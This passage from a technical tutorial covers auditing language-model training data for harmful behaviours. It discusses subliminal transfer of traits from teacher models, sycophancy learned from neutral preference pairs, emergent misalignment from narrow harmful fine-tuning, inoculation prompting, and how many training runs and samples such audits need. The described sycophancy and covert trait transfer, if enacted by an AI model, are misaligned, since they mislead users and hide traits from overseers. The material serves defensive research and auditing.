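A classifier or judge can't detect a preference for wolves in a list of numbers, and comparing text embeddings can't reveal it either. Training texts can even contradict the preference they produce. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), training on a teacher's paraphrases raised a student's preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points when the texts were unrelated to the preference, and by 18.1 points when they contradicted it.

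Influence scores could find the signal because they don't depend on what the text means. If $f$ is the rate of answers that mention wolves, the average gradient similarity of the training data at the starting model is $\nabla f^\top F\Delta$. An influence function also multiplies by the inverse Hessian, which is roughly $F^{-1}$ here. This removes the distortion from $F$ and leaves $\nabla f^\top\Delta$, the first-order effect of the teacher's shift on the behavior. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, the raw gradient aligned poorly with the teacher's vector, and partly inverting $F$ improved the alignment for all five traits they tested.

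The average score of a dataset can show an effect that individual scores don't. Each number in the data is a random draw from the teacher's probabilities, so most of its score is due to chance. If the scores of 100,000 tokens have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 50, the standard error of the mean is about 0.16, so the mean is clearly above 0. Data from a neutral teacher would have a mean of 0 and nearly the same spread. Its highest-scoring tokens would therefore look much like those of the wolf-loving teacher, and the two datasets would differ only by a small shift in the average.

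Weckbecker and colleagues tested whether influence scores are good enough for filtering. They tested three animals on each of three models, using the loss on answers that named the animal as the query. EK-FAC worked better than gradient similarity, perhaps because it uses the inverse Hessian. However, they computed the scores on a model that already had the preference. For Qwen2.5-3B and dogs, training on only the highest-scoring tenth of the tokens transmitted the preference as strongly as training on all of them. For elephants, the ranking separated the data much less well.

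Scoring whole sequences was less reliable than scoring tokens, and in three of the nine settings EK-FAC's ranking of sequences had no detectable effect. A sequence's score was the average of its tokens' scores, which could hide a few influential tokens. The best method overall used divergence tokens, the places where teachers with different favorite animals would write different numbers. An auditor needs those other teachers to find these tokens.

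#### Reading the whole dataset at once

Two newer methods don't require the auditor to know the trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) looks for the system prompt that would make the starting model most likely to produce the data. The method first optimizes a list of embedding vectors in place of a prompt, then asks the model to put this "soft prompt" into words, and keeps the wording that fits the data best. On number sequences from teacher models told to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls, 18 of 20 recovered prompts named the right animal. OPRO, which has a language model propose prompts after seeing some of the data, never named the right animal.

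Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, fine-tune the same model separately on several datasets from one teacher and compare the weight changes. They assume that the trait changes the weights by a similar amount every time, while the skills the datasets teach vary. Their estimate multiplies the mean change by the inverse of the covariance matrix across datasets. When the directions are uncorrelated, this means dividing the mean in each direction by its variance:

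| Direction | Change from each of three datasets | Mean | Variance | Mean ÷ variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 1 | 0.0067 | 150 |
| Skill | 3, 9, 3 | 5 | 8 | 0.6 |

In this invented example, the skill has the larger mean, but the estimate points almost entirely along the trait. In experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, subtracting the estimated direction from the weight change removed the animal preference with little loss of performance. Exaggerating the direction made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, which could let an auditor identify the trait.

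The methods are useful for different parts of an audit:

| Method | Auditor must know the trait | Picks out examples | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence scores | Yes | Yes | A query for the trait |
| Divergence tokens | Yes | Yes | Teachers with other traits |
| Recovering a prompt | No | No | A trait that a prompt can describe |
| Comparing weight changes | No | No | Several datasets from one teacher |

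Finding a trait in the data doesn't show that a student will acquire it. Hu and colleagues recovered the right animal from data that barely changed the behavior of Llama students. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise reports that students trained on data from a steered teacher always learn the teacher's steering vector, even when the trait doesn't appear in their answers.

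### Sycophancy from neutral preference pairs

Subliminal learning experiments use artificial data, but something similar happened in the training of a real model. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo 3 7B factual questions and then told it that its correct answers were wrong. The model switched to an incorrect answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO. Yang and colleagues had found little change in sycophancy between the same two checkpoints, but they used different tests.

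The preference data contains almost nothing that looks like this behavior. Only 4% of the conversations have more than one turn, and a search for users correcting a fact found 11 cases, none of them sycophantic. Preferred answers agreed with the user slightly less often than rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%). When only one of the two answers endorsed a false claim, that answer was preferred 10.6% of the time.

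The difference seems to come from which model wrote each answer. In about half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and the smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. On the same test, the larger model is 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller one. Training on only these pairs produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected answers produced a rate of 0.6%. Across 15 student models, each trained on answers from a different pair of teacher models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variance in the student's rate. Larger models tended to be more sycophantic, so some of this relationship may reflect the teachers' difference in ability rather than their difference in sycophancy.

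Blank and colleagues then ranked the pairs with Xiao and Aranguri's activation method. Removing the 60,000 top-ranked pairs, almost a quarter of the data, did not reduce sycophancy. Random subsets of the pairs written by the two Qwen models produced the full effect once they contained about 75,000 pairs. By that measure, a developer could delete more than 70% of the dataset without reducing sycophancy. Changing which models write the answers would be more effective.

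### Teachers and tasks

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, separate the effect of the teacher model from the effect of the data. They made Llama 3.1 8B misaligned by training it on a narrow set of harmful answers, then used this model to teach a fresh copy of the original, which had a misalignment rate of 6.7%. When the teacher wrote the training answers, they removed the misaligned ones before training the copy.

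| How the student learned | Everyday prompts | Math problems |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the teacher's answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Matching all the teacher's probabilities on those answers | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| Writing its own answers, which the teacher scored | 67.2% | 24.5% |

The filter may have missed some subtly bad advice in the answers to everyday prompts, so the math results are better evidence of subliminal transfer. The math results are lower, even though there were more than six times as many math problems as everyday prompts.

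In another test, the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities on the math problems' reference solutions, which the teacher hadn't written. The student's misalignment rate still reached 21.8%. Filtering those texts could not have removed the cause, which was in the teacher's probabilities. Matching an aligned teacher's probabilities could also restore a misaligned student's alignment, even on the harmful texts that cause misalignment in ordinary fine-tuning.

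The kind of data matters in ordinary fine-tuning too. Askin and colleagues built 12 harmful datasets, one for each combination of three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). Misalignment usually spread most strongly to prompts with the same task, and the subject mattered less. Training on bad medical tutoring, for example, is more likely to affect sports tutoring than medical summaries. This is another reason not to group training data by topic alone.

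They found the same pattern in an artificial language, where they could also control pretraining. For the hardest task, raising the share of "misaligned" pretraining examples from 32.5% to 100% roughly doubled how far later fine-tuning spread misalignment, from about 7% to 15%. For the easiest task, it made little difference. So the effect of pretraining data on the final rate can depend on the fine-tuning data that follows.

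### The same examples with a different instruction

Inoculation prompting changes the effect of harmful examples without changing the examples. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, cheating on tasks, and unpopular tastes in art and music. In a second version of each dataset, they put the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." before every example. When they tested the models without this prompt, those trained on the second version gave far fewer misaligned answers than those trained on the first, but they still showed the narrow behavior in their training data, such as writing insecure code.

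The meaning of the instruction matters. For insecure code, a prompt that described the code's subtle errors worked, while a similarly worded prompt that didn't mention errors had no such effect. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the harmful answer less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. This effect could be large. If a model chooses between two answers, the push that an example gives to the log-odds of its answer is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the answer's current probability. If the instruction raises $p$ from 1% to 98%, this factor falls from 0.99 to 0.02.

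The argument holds almost exactly for number sequences from a prompted teacher. If the student's training examples include the teacher's system prompt, the student already assigns the same probabilities as the teacher, so on average it has nothing left to learn. Tan and colleagues report only early evidence that inoculation works for subliminal learning.

The inoculation instruction lowers the rate of misaligned answers on ordinary prompts, but may leave a higher rate on others. Some system prompts at test time, including one about writing code, could still bring out misaligned answers.

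An influence score applies to an example in its training context, not to the answer's text alone. An auditor who scores harmful answers without the system prompts that accompanied them in training could greatly overestimate their effect.

### When effects don't add up

An example's context also includes the rest of the training data. Suppose an auditor suspects two batches, A and B, and can retrain the model on every combination of them. The table gives invented rates of harmful advice for two kinds of case.

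| Suspect data included | Redundant batches | Complementary batches |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 40% | 40% |
| Only A | 40% | 0% |
| Only B | 40% | 0% |
| Neither | 0% | 0% |

Two batches of training data can together raise the rate of a behavior by 40 points, even though removing either one alone gives a misleading measure of its effect. If the batches are redundant, either one is enough to produce the full increase, so removing just one changes nothing and each has an attribution of zero. The bad-advice data is redundant, since 5% of it can produce as much misalignment as the whole. If the batches are complementary, they have an effect only together, so removing either one lowers the rate by the full 40 points. Their attributions then sum to 80, twice the effect of removing both.

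A Shapley value averages a batch's contribution over every order in which the batches could be added. In both cases, each batch's value is 20 points. These values sum to the correct total, but they don't show whether deleting one batch would be enough to remove the behavior.

An experiment by Tan and colleagues shows a complementary interaction. They taught a model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish, then fine-tuned it on Spanish answers with the system prompt "You are Bob." This prompt kept the model from learning to speak Spanish in general, but only if the earlier training had linked Bob with Spanish. A similar link between Alice and capital letters worked less well.

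#### Summed influence scores

*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) compared the summed scores of groups of training examples with the results of retraining logistic regressions without each group. The comparison covered five datasets, with 1,700 groups per dataset, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the examples. Many groups were chosen so that their examples were as similar to each other or as influential as possible. The sums ranked the groups well, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99, but usually underestimated how much the model changed.

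Redundancy explains the underestimation. Suppose a group consists of $k$ copies of one example, each with a predicted effect $I$, and each copy supplies a share $h$ of the curvature that holds the model in place in the relevant direction. To a good approximation, the effect of removing the group is

$$\frac{kI}{1-kh}.$$

The sum of the scores gives only the numerator of the effect. With $h=0.1$ and $I=1$, the scores of five copies sum to 5 and those of nine sum to 9, but removing them has effects of 10 and 90. The gap widens because each removal leaves less data to counteract the change.

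This can also reverse a ranking. Six unrelated examples with $I=1$ and a negligible $h$ have a summed score of 6, which is close to their real effect. They would rank above the five copies, whose real effect is 10. Koh and colleagues constructed artificial datasets where the sums ranked groups badly or had the wrong sign, and they couldn't fully explain why the sums worked so much better on real datasets. Their models were also convex, with a single best setting of the parameters. Correlations may not be as high for a fine-tuned language model, where one group of examples can change what the model learns from another.

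### When to retrain on subsets

Summed scores are a reasonable way to rank small groups of similar examples when the rest of the training stays fixed. Retraining on subsets becomes necessary in a few situations:

- The auditor plans to remove most of the data that teaches a behavior, where the sums are least accurate.
- Removing the highest-scoring examples doesn't lower the rate. The behavior may come from other data, or the remaining examples may be enough to teach it.
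- The planned change is to the context, such as a new system prompt, a different teacher or swapped preference labels. Scores from the old training run don't apply to the new one.
- Two groups might be redundant or complementary. Telling which requires all four combinations in the table above.

Testing combinations of sources quickly increases the number of training runs. OLMo 3's 22 fine-tuning sources form 231 pairs, and each pair would need its own runs. An auditor can start with sources that share a teacher model or a task, because those are the most likely to teach the same thing. An auditor can also remove increasingly large random portions of a suspect source. If the behavior's rate stays flat until little of the source is left, as it did for OLMo 3's preference pairs, searching for a few responsible examples is probably a waste of time.

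## How many samples, prompts and training runs are needed?

To tell whether removing a subset $S$ lowers the rate of harmful advice from 45% to 40%, an auditor needs about 1,530 independent answers from each of the two models. If models trained on the same data typically differ by 5 points, the auditor also needs about 16 training runs with $S$ and 16 without it. The training runs usually take more compute than generating the answers.

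### Where the variation comes from

Let $y_{spj}$ be the judge's label for answer $j$ to prompt $p$ from the model trained in run $s$. It is a sum of five parts:

$$y_{spj}=\mu+a_s+b_p+c_{sp}+e_{spj}$$

Here $\mu$ is the propensity. The other parts are how far this run's model lies above or below average ($a_s$), how strongly this prompt brings out the behavior in any model ($b_p$), how unusual this model is on this prompt ($c_{sp}$), and chance in sampling the answer ($e_{spj}$). With $n$ runs, $m$ prompts and $k$ answers to each prompt, the measured rate has variance

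$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{m}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}\times\text{prompt}}}{nm}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}}{nmk}.$$

*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) uses this model, which comes from the theory of educational testing, to plan machine-learning experiments. Only the last term contains $k$, so sampling more answers can't reduce the other three. The table shows an invented example with a rate of 45%, 12 runs and 44 prompts. Its figures are in percentage points.

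| Source of variation | Standard deviation | Error with 10 answers per prompt | Error with 100 answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 5 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Prompt | 24 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Run × prompt | 10 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Answer | 42 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The squares of the errors add, so collecting ten times as many answers reduces the total error only from 4.03 to 3.99 points. The prompt term matters only if the auditor wants to draw conclusions about other prompts of the same kind. For the rate on these 44 prompts alone, the error is 1.6 points.

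Adding prompts doesn't reduce the variance from training runs either. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that sampling noise affects each question separately, while a training seed can shift the answers to many questions at once.

Studies often measure only some of these parts. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* reports misalignment rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% for models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice, from eight answers to each of 168 prompts. If the 1,344 answers were independent, each rate would have a standard error of about 1.2 or 1.3 points. But if 30% of the variance were between prompts, eight answers to one prompt would be equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones, and the standard error for claims about new prompts would be about 2.1 points.

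The 7.7-point gap between the medical and financial models is larger than that, but the study compares only one model per dataset. If runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 7 points even when the datasets are equally harmful. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* also has only one run for each of its 104 combinations of model and dataset, and 16 runs for each would take 1,664 runs.

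### Telling two rates apart

Researchers usually plan for 80% power and 5% significance. That means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size, and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. If one observation has variance $v_1$ in the first condition and $v_2$ in the second, detecting a difference $\delta$ takes

$$n=(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{v_1+v_2}{\delta^2}\approx 7.85\,\frac{v_1+v_2}{\delta^2}$$

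observations per condition. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at 5%, and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The formula assumes independent observations, equal numbers in both conditions and an approximately normal average.

For binary labels, each observation is one answer, with variance $p(1-p)$. Distinguishing a rate of 45% from one of 40% therefore takes $7.85\times(0.2475+0.24)/0.05^2\approx1{,}530$ answers per condition. These answers can show that two particular models differ, but not that $S$ caused the difference.

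To show that, the auditor has to treat each run's rate as one observation. With a standard deviation of 5 points between runs and a shift of 5 points, the formula gives $7.85\times(25+25)/25=15.7$, or 16 runs per condition. A t-test needs about one more because it accounts for the uncertainty in estimating the standard deviation from the same few runs. The calculation assumes that the auditor measures each run's rate exactly. With the figures from the invented example, the auditor needs 20 runs per condition if each model answers each of the 44 prompts 10 times, and 43 if it answers each prompt only once.

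The best number of answers per run depends on what each costs. If one run costs as much as $C$ answers, the auditor gets the smallest error for a given budget by sampling about

$$\sqrt{C\,\frac{\text{variance of one answer}}{\text{variance between runs}}}$$

answers from each model. Suppose a fine-tuning run costs as much as sampling and judging 10,000 answers. In the invented example, the best number is then about 800 answers per run, or 18 per prompt. Beyond that, the money is better spent on another run.

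### Using the same prompts in both conditions

If the auditor tests both sets of models on the same prompts, each prompt's general tendency to bring out the behavior cancels when one set's rate is subtracted from the other's. In the invented example, the error in this difference is 5.7 points with separate samples of prompts and 2.3 points with the same prompts.

The variation between prompts doesn't cancel completely, because removing $S$ may lower the rate a lot on some prompts and hardly at all on others. If this effect has a standard deviation of 10 points across prompts, the average over 44 of them has an extra error of 1.5 points as an estimate for new prompts, which only more prompts can reduce.

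Wang measured the benefit of shared questions on tests of ability. HumanEval, for example, has 164 programming problems. For two typical models that solve about half of them, the smallest significant differences are:

| Comparison | Smallest difference with $p<0.05$ |
|---|---|
| Different problems, one answer each | 11 points |
| Same problems, one answer each | 8 points |
| Different problems, many answers each | 8 points |
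| Same problems, many answers each | 2 to 4 points |

These are thresholds for significance, not for 80% power. A study would miss a real difference exactly at the threshold about half the time.

More answers help so much here because similar models find the same problems hard. Comparing them on the same problems cancels out that difficulty, and most of the remaining noise comes from sampling. Wang found this pattern on most tests, along with a rule of thumb that the difference between two models has a variance of about $p(1-p)$ per question when each model answers once. That is roughly half the variance with separate questions, so telling 45% from 40% would take about 780 shared prompts instead of 1,530 answers per condition. The rule is based only on tests with correct and incorrect answers, and may not hold for harmful advice.

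An auditor can estimate answer noise from disagreements between answers to the same prompt. In a simulation with 100 questions, this estimate was far more precise than one made by repeating the whole evaluation five times and measuring how much the overall rate varied, which had about 500 times the variance. Estimating training noise requires several training runs, because each run gives only one draw of the training seed, however many prompts the model answers.

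### Measuring the parts in a pilot study

Reveron-Fonseca measured all four parts for small reinforcement-learning agents that had to find and pick up a red ball. The 60 training runs covered 30 seeds for each of two network designs, one with memory and one without. The test maps play the role of prompts, and each trained agent repeated the test three times.

Agents with memory succeeded 84.0% of the time and those without it 58.9%, a gap of 25.1 points. Only a quarter of the variance in this gap between seeds came from evaluation noise. Repeating the evaluation therefore saves few training runs: detecting a 5-point gap would take 43 seeds with one evaluation per agent and 36 with three.

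By contrast, evaluation noise made up about 76% of the variance in a yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent had learned the task, and repeating the evaluation changed the verdict for 8 of the 30 agents with memory. Detecting a 10-point difference in how often agents pass would take 93 seeds, compared with 11 for a 10-point difference in the success rate itself. A release rule that rejects any model with a harmful-advice rate above 30% also gives a yes-or-no verdict, which could be just as unreliable for models close to the limit.

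Estimating the gap to within 5 points took 21 seeds for the 64 test maps, but 178 seeds for maps in general. Adding maps would have been a much more efficient way to improve the general estimate than adding seeds.

The study trained both designs with the same seeds, which could cancel some training noise. The standard deviations between runs were 8.7 and 8.2 points, so the difference between unrelated runs would have a standard deviation of 12.0 points. The 43 seeds imply about 11.7 points for runs that share a seed, so sharing seeds hardly helped. Sharing seeds may help more in fine-tuning, where both models can start from the same weights and see mostly the same examples. If the rates of models with the same seed have a correlation of $r$, the number of runs needed changes from 16 to about $16(1-r)$. An auditor can estimate $r$ from a few pairs of runs before deciding how many to train.

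### Means, spreads and single examples

The table compares how many training runs different questions require, assuming that rates are normally distributed across runs with a standard deviation of 5 points and that measurement error is negligible.

| Question about removing data | Runs per condition |
|---|---|
| Does the mean rate shift by 5 points? | 16 |
| Does the mean rate shift by 2 points? | 99 |
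| Does the standard deviation between runs double? | 18 |
| Does the standard deviation rise by a quarter? | 159 |
| Does one example shift the mean by $1/1{,}180$ of 5 points? | 22 million |

The standard deviation estimated from $n$ runs has a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{2(n-1)}$, which is 21% for the 12 runs per dataset in the bad-advice experiment. This is accurate enough to find a dataset that makes training much less predictable, but not to rank datasets that differ slightly. An auditor looking for data that changes the spread but not the mean has to do the extra training runs or rely on predictions like those of Mlodozeniec and colleagues.

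Occasional bad runs are even harder to study. If one run in 20 produces a dangerous model, there is a 54% chance that 12 runs will include none. The auditor needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

The effect of a single example is too small to measure with a feasible number of training runs. Suppose the most influential fifth of the bad career advice has a 5-point effect, split equally among its 1,180 examples. Each example then accounts for about 0.004 points. The number of runs needed grows with the square of $1/\delta$, so detecting an effect 1,180 times smaller takes 1.4 million times as many runs, or about 22 million per condition.

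*A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* concludes from this kind of noise that researchers should trust attribution scores only where an example affects a prediction consistently across runs. Such cases were rare in its experiments. For a propensity, the auditor can avoid the problem by adding up many examples. The auditor can test whether removing the top 1,180 examples lowers the rate, even though the score for a single example may be impossible to check.

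### Testing many subsets

An auditor who tests many subsets needs more runs, because each subset needs its own models and because more tests produce more false alarms. For example, an auditor might leave out each of OLMo 3's 22 fine-tuning sources in turn. If none of them affects the behavior, 22 independent tests at a 5% significance level would have a 68% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

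The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. This raises the 1.96 in the formula to 3.05 and the number of runs per condition from 16 to 31. The total is then 713 runs, including the 31 on the full dataset that all the comparisons share.

The auditor can reduce this total by training more models on the full dataset, because every comparison uses those runs. With 87 full-data runs and 19 for each source, the total falls to 505 and the power stays about the same.

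The number of runs can fall much further if the sources' effects are additive. The auditor can include about half of the sources in each run, using a balanced design that varies each source independently. Every run then provides information about every source, and just over 60 runs are enough to detect 5-point effects. However, this design measures what a source adds when about half of the others are missing, which overstates the effect of removing a redundant source from the full dataset.

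Picking the largest of many measured effects also exaggerates it. With 16 runs per condition and 22 sources that have no effect, the largest measured effect would still average about 2.4 points. The auditor should therefore remeasure the selected source's effect with new runs.

### Checking attribution scores with fewer runs

Random subsets are also the basis of the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which tests how well an attribution method predicts the outputs of retrained models. Vary and colleagues looked for ways to estimate the LDS with fewer runs. To test these, they retrained an image classifier 12,000 times and the language models BERT and GPT-2 8,000 times each.

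When outputs are averaged over $R$ runs per subset, training noise divides the measured correlation between predictions and outputs by $\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}$, where $\lambda$ is the variance between runs on the same subset divided by the variance between subsets. The noise averages to zero whatever the method predicts, so it raises the variance of the outputs without changing their covariance with the predictions.

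The noise-to-signal ratio $\lambda$ differed greatly between the three tasks. The last three columns show the score that the formula gives for a perfect attribution method:

| Task | Median $\lambda$ | 1 run per subset | 5 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (ResNet-9) | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Question answering (BERT) | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Wikipedia text (GPT-2) | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

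#### Subtracting the noise

The usual way to reduce the noise is to average over more runs per subset, which leaves fewer subsets for the same compute. Vary and colleagues prove that with $N$ runs in total and $R$ runs per subset, the error is at most on the order of $\sqrt{R/N}+\lambda/R$. The first term comes from having few subsets and the second from the noise that remains after averaging. This bound is smallest when $R$ grows in proportion to $N^{1/3}$, and it then shrinks as $N^{-1/3}$.

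Their alternative is to estimate the noise and subtract it:

1. Train at least two models on each subset.
2. Compute the variance between models trained on the same subset, and average it over subsets.
3. Divide this average by $R$, subtract it from the variance of the subsets' mean outputs, and use the result to compute the correlation.

With the correction, the error shrinks as $N^{-1/2}$ for a fixed number of runs per subset. If these bounds describe the real errors, halving the error takes four times as many runs with the correction and eight times as many with plain averaging. On the image classifier, two runs per subset with the correction left much less bias than 20 without it.

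Published scores usually come from about five runs per subset and still contain some noise. To make new results comparable with published ones, Vary and colleagues also estimate the score that five runs would have given. Using two runs per subset, they matched the accuracy of the standard method with between a fifth and half as many retrainings.

Using few subsets causes a separate bias, usually making the rank correlation too close to zero. An unbiased formula from 1948 fixes this. For the image classifier, 32 subsets with the formula were as accurate as 96 without it. The attribution scores are also noisy because they depend on which trained model the method analyzes. The disagreement between two models' scores was usually enough to forecast the LDS of a larger ensemble to within 0.01.

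#### Do the corrections work for rates?

The experiments measured classification margins and losses on texts, not rates of behavior. The correction for training noise should also work for rates, because it only requires independent runs and outputs without extreme outliers, and a rate always lies between 0 and 1. If the auditor samples new answers from every model, sampling noise becomes part of the variance between runs, so the correction removes it too. It can't remove errors that the judge makes consistently.

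The other corrections are less useful for a propensity. Converting the corrected correlation into a rank correlation assumes that predictions and outputs are jointly normal, which they aren't when rates are near zero or split into two groups. The formula for small numbers of subsets also assumes no ties, but several subsets could easily have a measured rate of exactly zero. An auditor can avoid both problems by reporting the ordinary correlation.

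Using fewer subsets depends on having many queries. Vary and colleagues averaged the classifier's score over 2,000 images, which removed most of the random error and left bias as the main problem. An auditor who studies one rate has only one query, so with 32 subsets and a true correlation of 0.3, the random error is about 0.16, while the bias is about 0.01. Reducing the random error to 0.05 would take roughly 330 subsets, even without training noise.

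The noise-to-signal ratio may also be much larger for rates. In the bad-advice experiment, removing a random fifth of the data hardly changed the rate. Suppose the true rates of random subsets differ by only 1 point, while the rates of repeated runs on the same subset differ by 5. Then $\lambda$ is 25, and a perfect method would score 0.20 with one run per subset.

The correction alone wouldn't solve this. With 100 subsets and two runs on each, the estimated variance between subsets would average 1 squared point with a standard error of 2.6, so it would be negative about a third of the time. The theoretical bound on the corrected error is smallest when $R$ is about equal to $\lambda$, which here means about 25 runs per subset. Choosing subsets that differ more would probably work better, for example by removing examples with similar influence scores together, but the result would no longer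 be a standard LDS.

### Rare behaviors

Distinguishing a rate of 0.1% from 0.2% takes $7.85\times(0.000999+0.001996)/0.001^2\approx23{,}500$ independent answers per condition. The auditor would expect only about 24 harmful answers at the lower rate and 47 at the higher.

Rare behaviors don't necessarily need more training runs than common ones. If a model's rate typically varies between runs by half its size, an auditor who can measure each rate exactly needs 10 runs per condition to detect the doubling. Spreading 23,500 answers over 10 runs isn't enough, because sampling noise adds to the variation between runs. With 2,350 answers per run, the auditor needs about 20 runs per condition.

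#### Climbing toward the rare event

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of answers needed with a method called RareTrap, which replaces one very small probability with a product of larger ones. In one experiment, the rare event was an answer by Qwen3-14B with a repetition score of at least 0.99, on a scale from 0 (no repeated phrases) to 1.

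RareTrap starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 that produce the most repetitive answers, which here scored at least 0.382. It makes small random changes to these prompts, and accepts a changed prompt only if its answer also reaches that score. This gives a new set of 1,000 prompts. The best tenth of them scored at least 0.566, and the best tenth of the next set at least 0.646. In the fourth set, 41% of the prompts reached 0.99, so the estimated probability is

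$$0.1\times0.1\times0.1\times0.41=0.00041.$$

This took 3,700 evaluations. The same number of independent prompts would have produced the event only 1.5 times on average. In all four comparisons with direct sampling, the average of five RareTrap estimates fell within direct sampling's 95% interval. Eshra and colleagues don't claim that RareTrap is accurate for probabilities much smaller than those they could check this way.

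RareTrap's saving depends on a score that rises gradually toward the event. A judge's graded score might work for harmful advice, since a prompt that produces slightly bad advice may be close to one that produces terrible advice. RareTrap would not help with a backdoor that activates only on an exact phrase, because similar phrases would not raise the score.

The result also depends heavily on how the method generates prompts. RareTrap uses a second model's vocabulary to turn random numbers into 40-token strings, and changing that model altered some estimates by a factor of up to 100. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe the probabilities as reference measures, not as estimates of how often users would see the behavior. An auditor could still use the same distribution of prompts to compare models trained with and without $S$, but a change in the rate on random token strings may be weak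 evidence of a change on ordinary questions.

#### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict risks in prompts that nobody has tested yet. They estimate the probability of the behavior separately for each test prompt, and then study how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts. If $Q(n)$ is the probability that one prompt in $n$ reaches or exceeds, they assume that for large $n$

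$$-\ln Q(n)=C\,n^{-\alpha}.$$

This follows from extreme value theory if the highest values have a Gumbel tail. The researchers fit the two constants to the ten most dangerous prompts in the test set.

Suppose one prompt in 100 produces the behavior with a probability of at least 0.001%, and one in 1,000 does so with a probability of at least 0.1%. Then $-\ln Q$ is 11.5 at $n = 100$ and 6.9 at $n = 1{,}000$, so it is multiplied by 0.6 for every tenfold increase in $n$. The formula predicts a probability of 1.6% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 8.3% for the worst in 100,000.

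In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how likely the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts was to elicit that information. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

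Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful text. The model computes this probability directly, so the researchers could measure values far too small to find by sampling. But this probability can fall while the model becomes more likely to express the same harmful content in other words. When the researchers sampled answers instead, they used 100 for each of 10,000 prompts (500 for some substances), or at least a million for the full set.

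The forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and that the test set is large enough to have reached the tail. The curve is also fitted to only ten prompts, so a different test set can give a noticeably different forecast. Even so, the forecasts give the auditor some information about behavior across up to a thousand times as many prompts as the test set contains.

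For attribution, an auditor could make one forecast for models trained with $S$ and another for models trained without it. If each forecast can be wrong by a factor of ten, the auditor might detect that $S$ raised the worst-case risk a thousandfold, but could easily miss a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2%. Using the same prompts for both forecasts might cancel some of the error, though Jones and colleagues didn't test such comparisons. The forecasts also concern the most dangerous prompts, whose risk can change a lot while the average rate stays almost the same.
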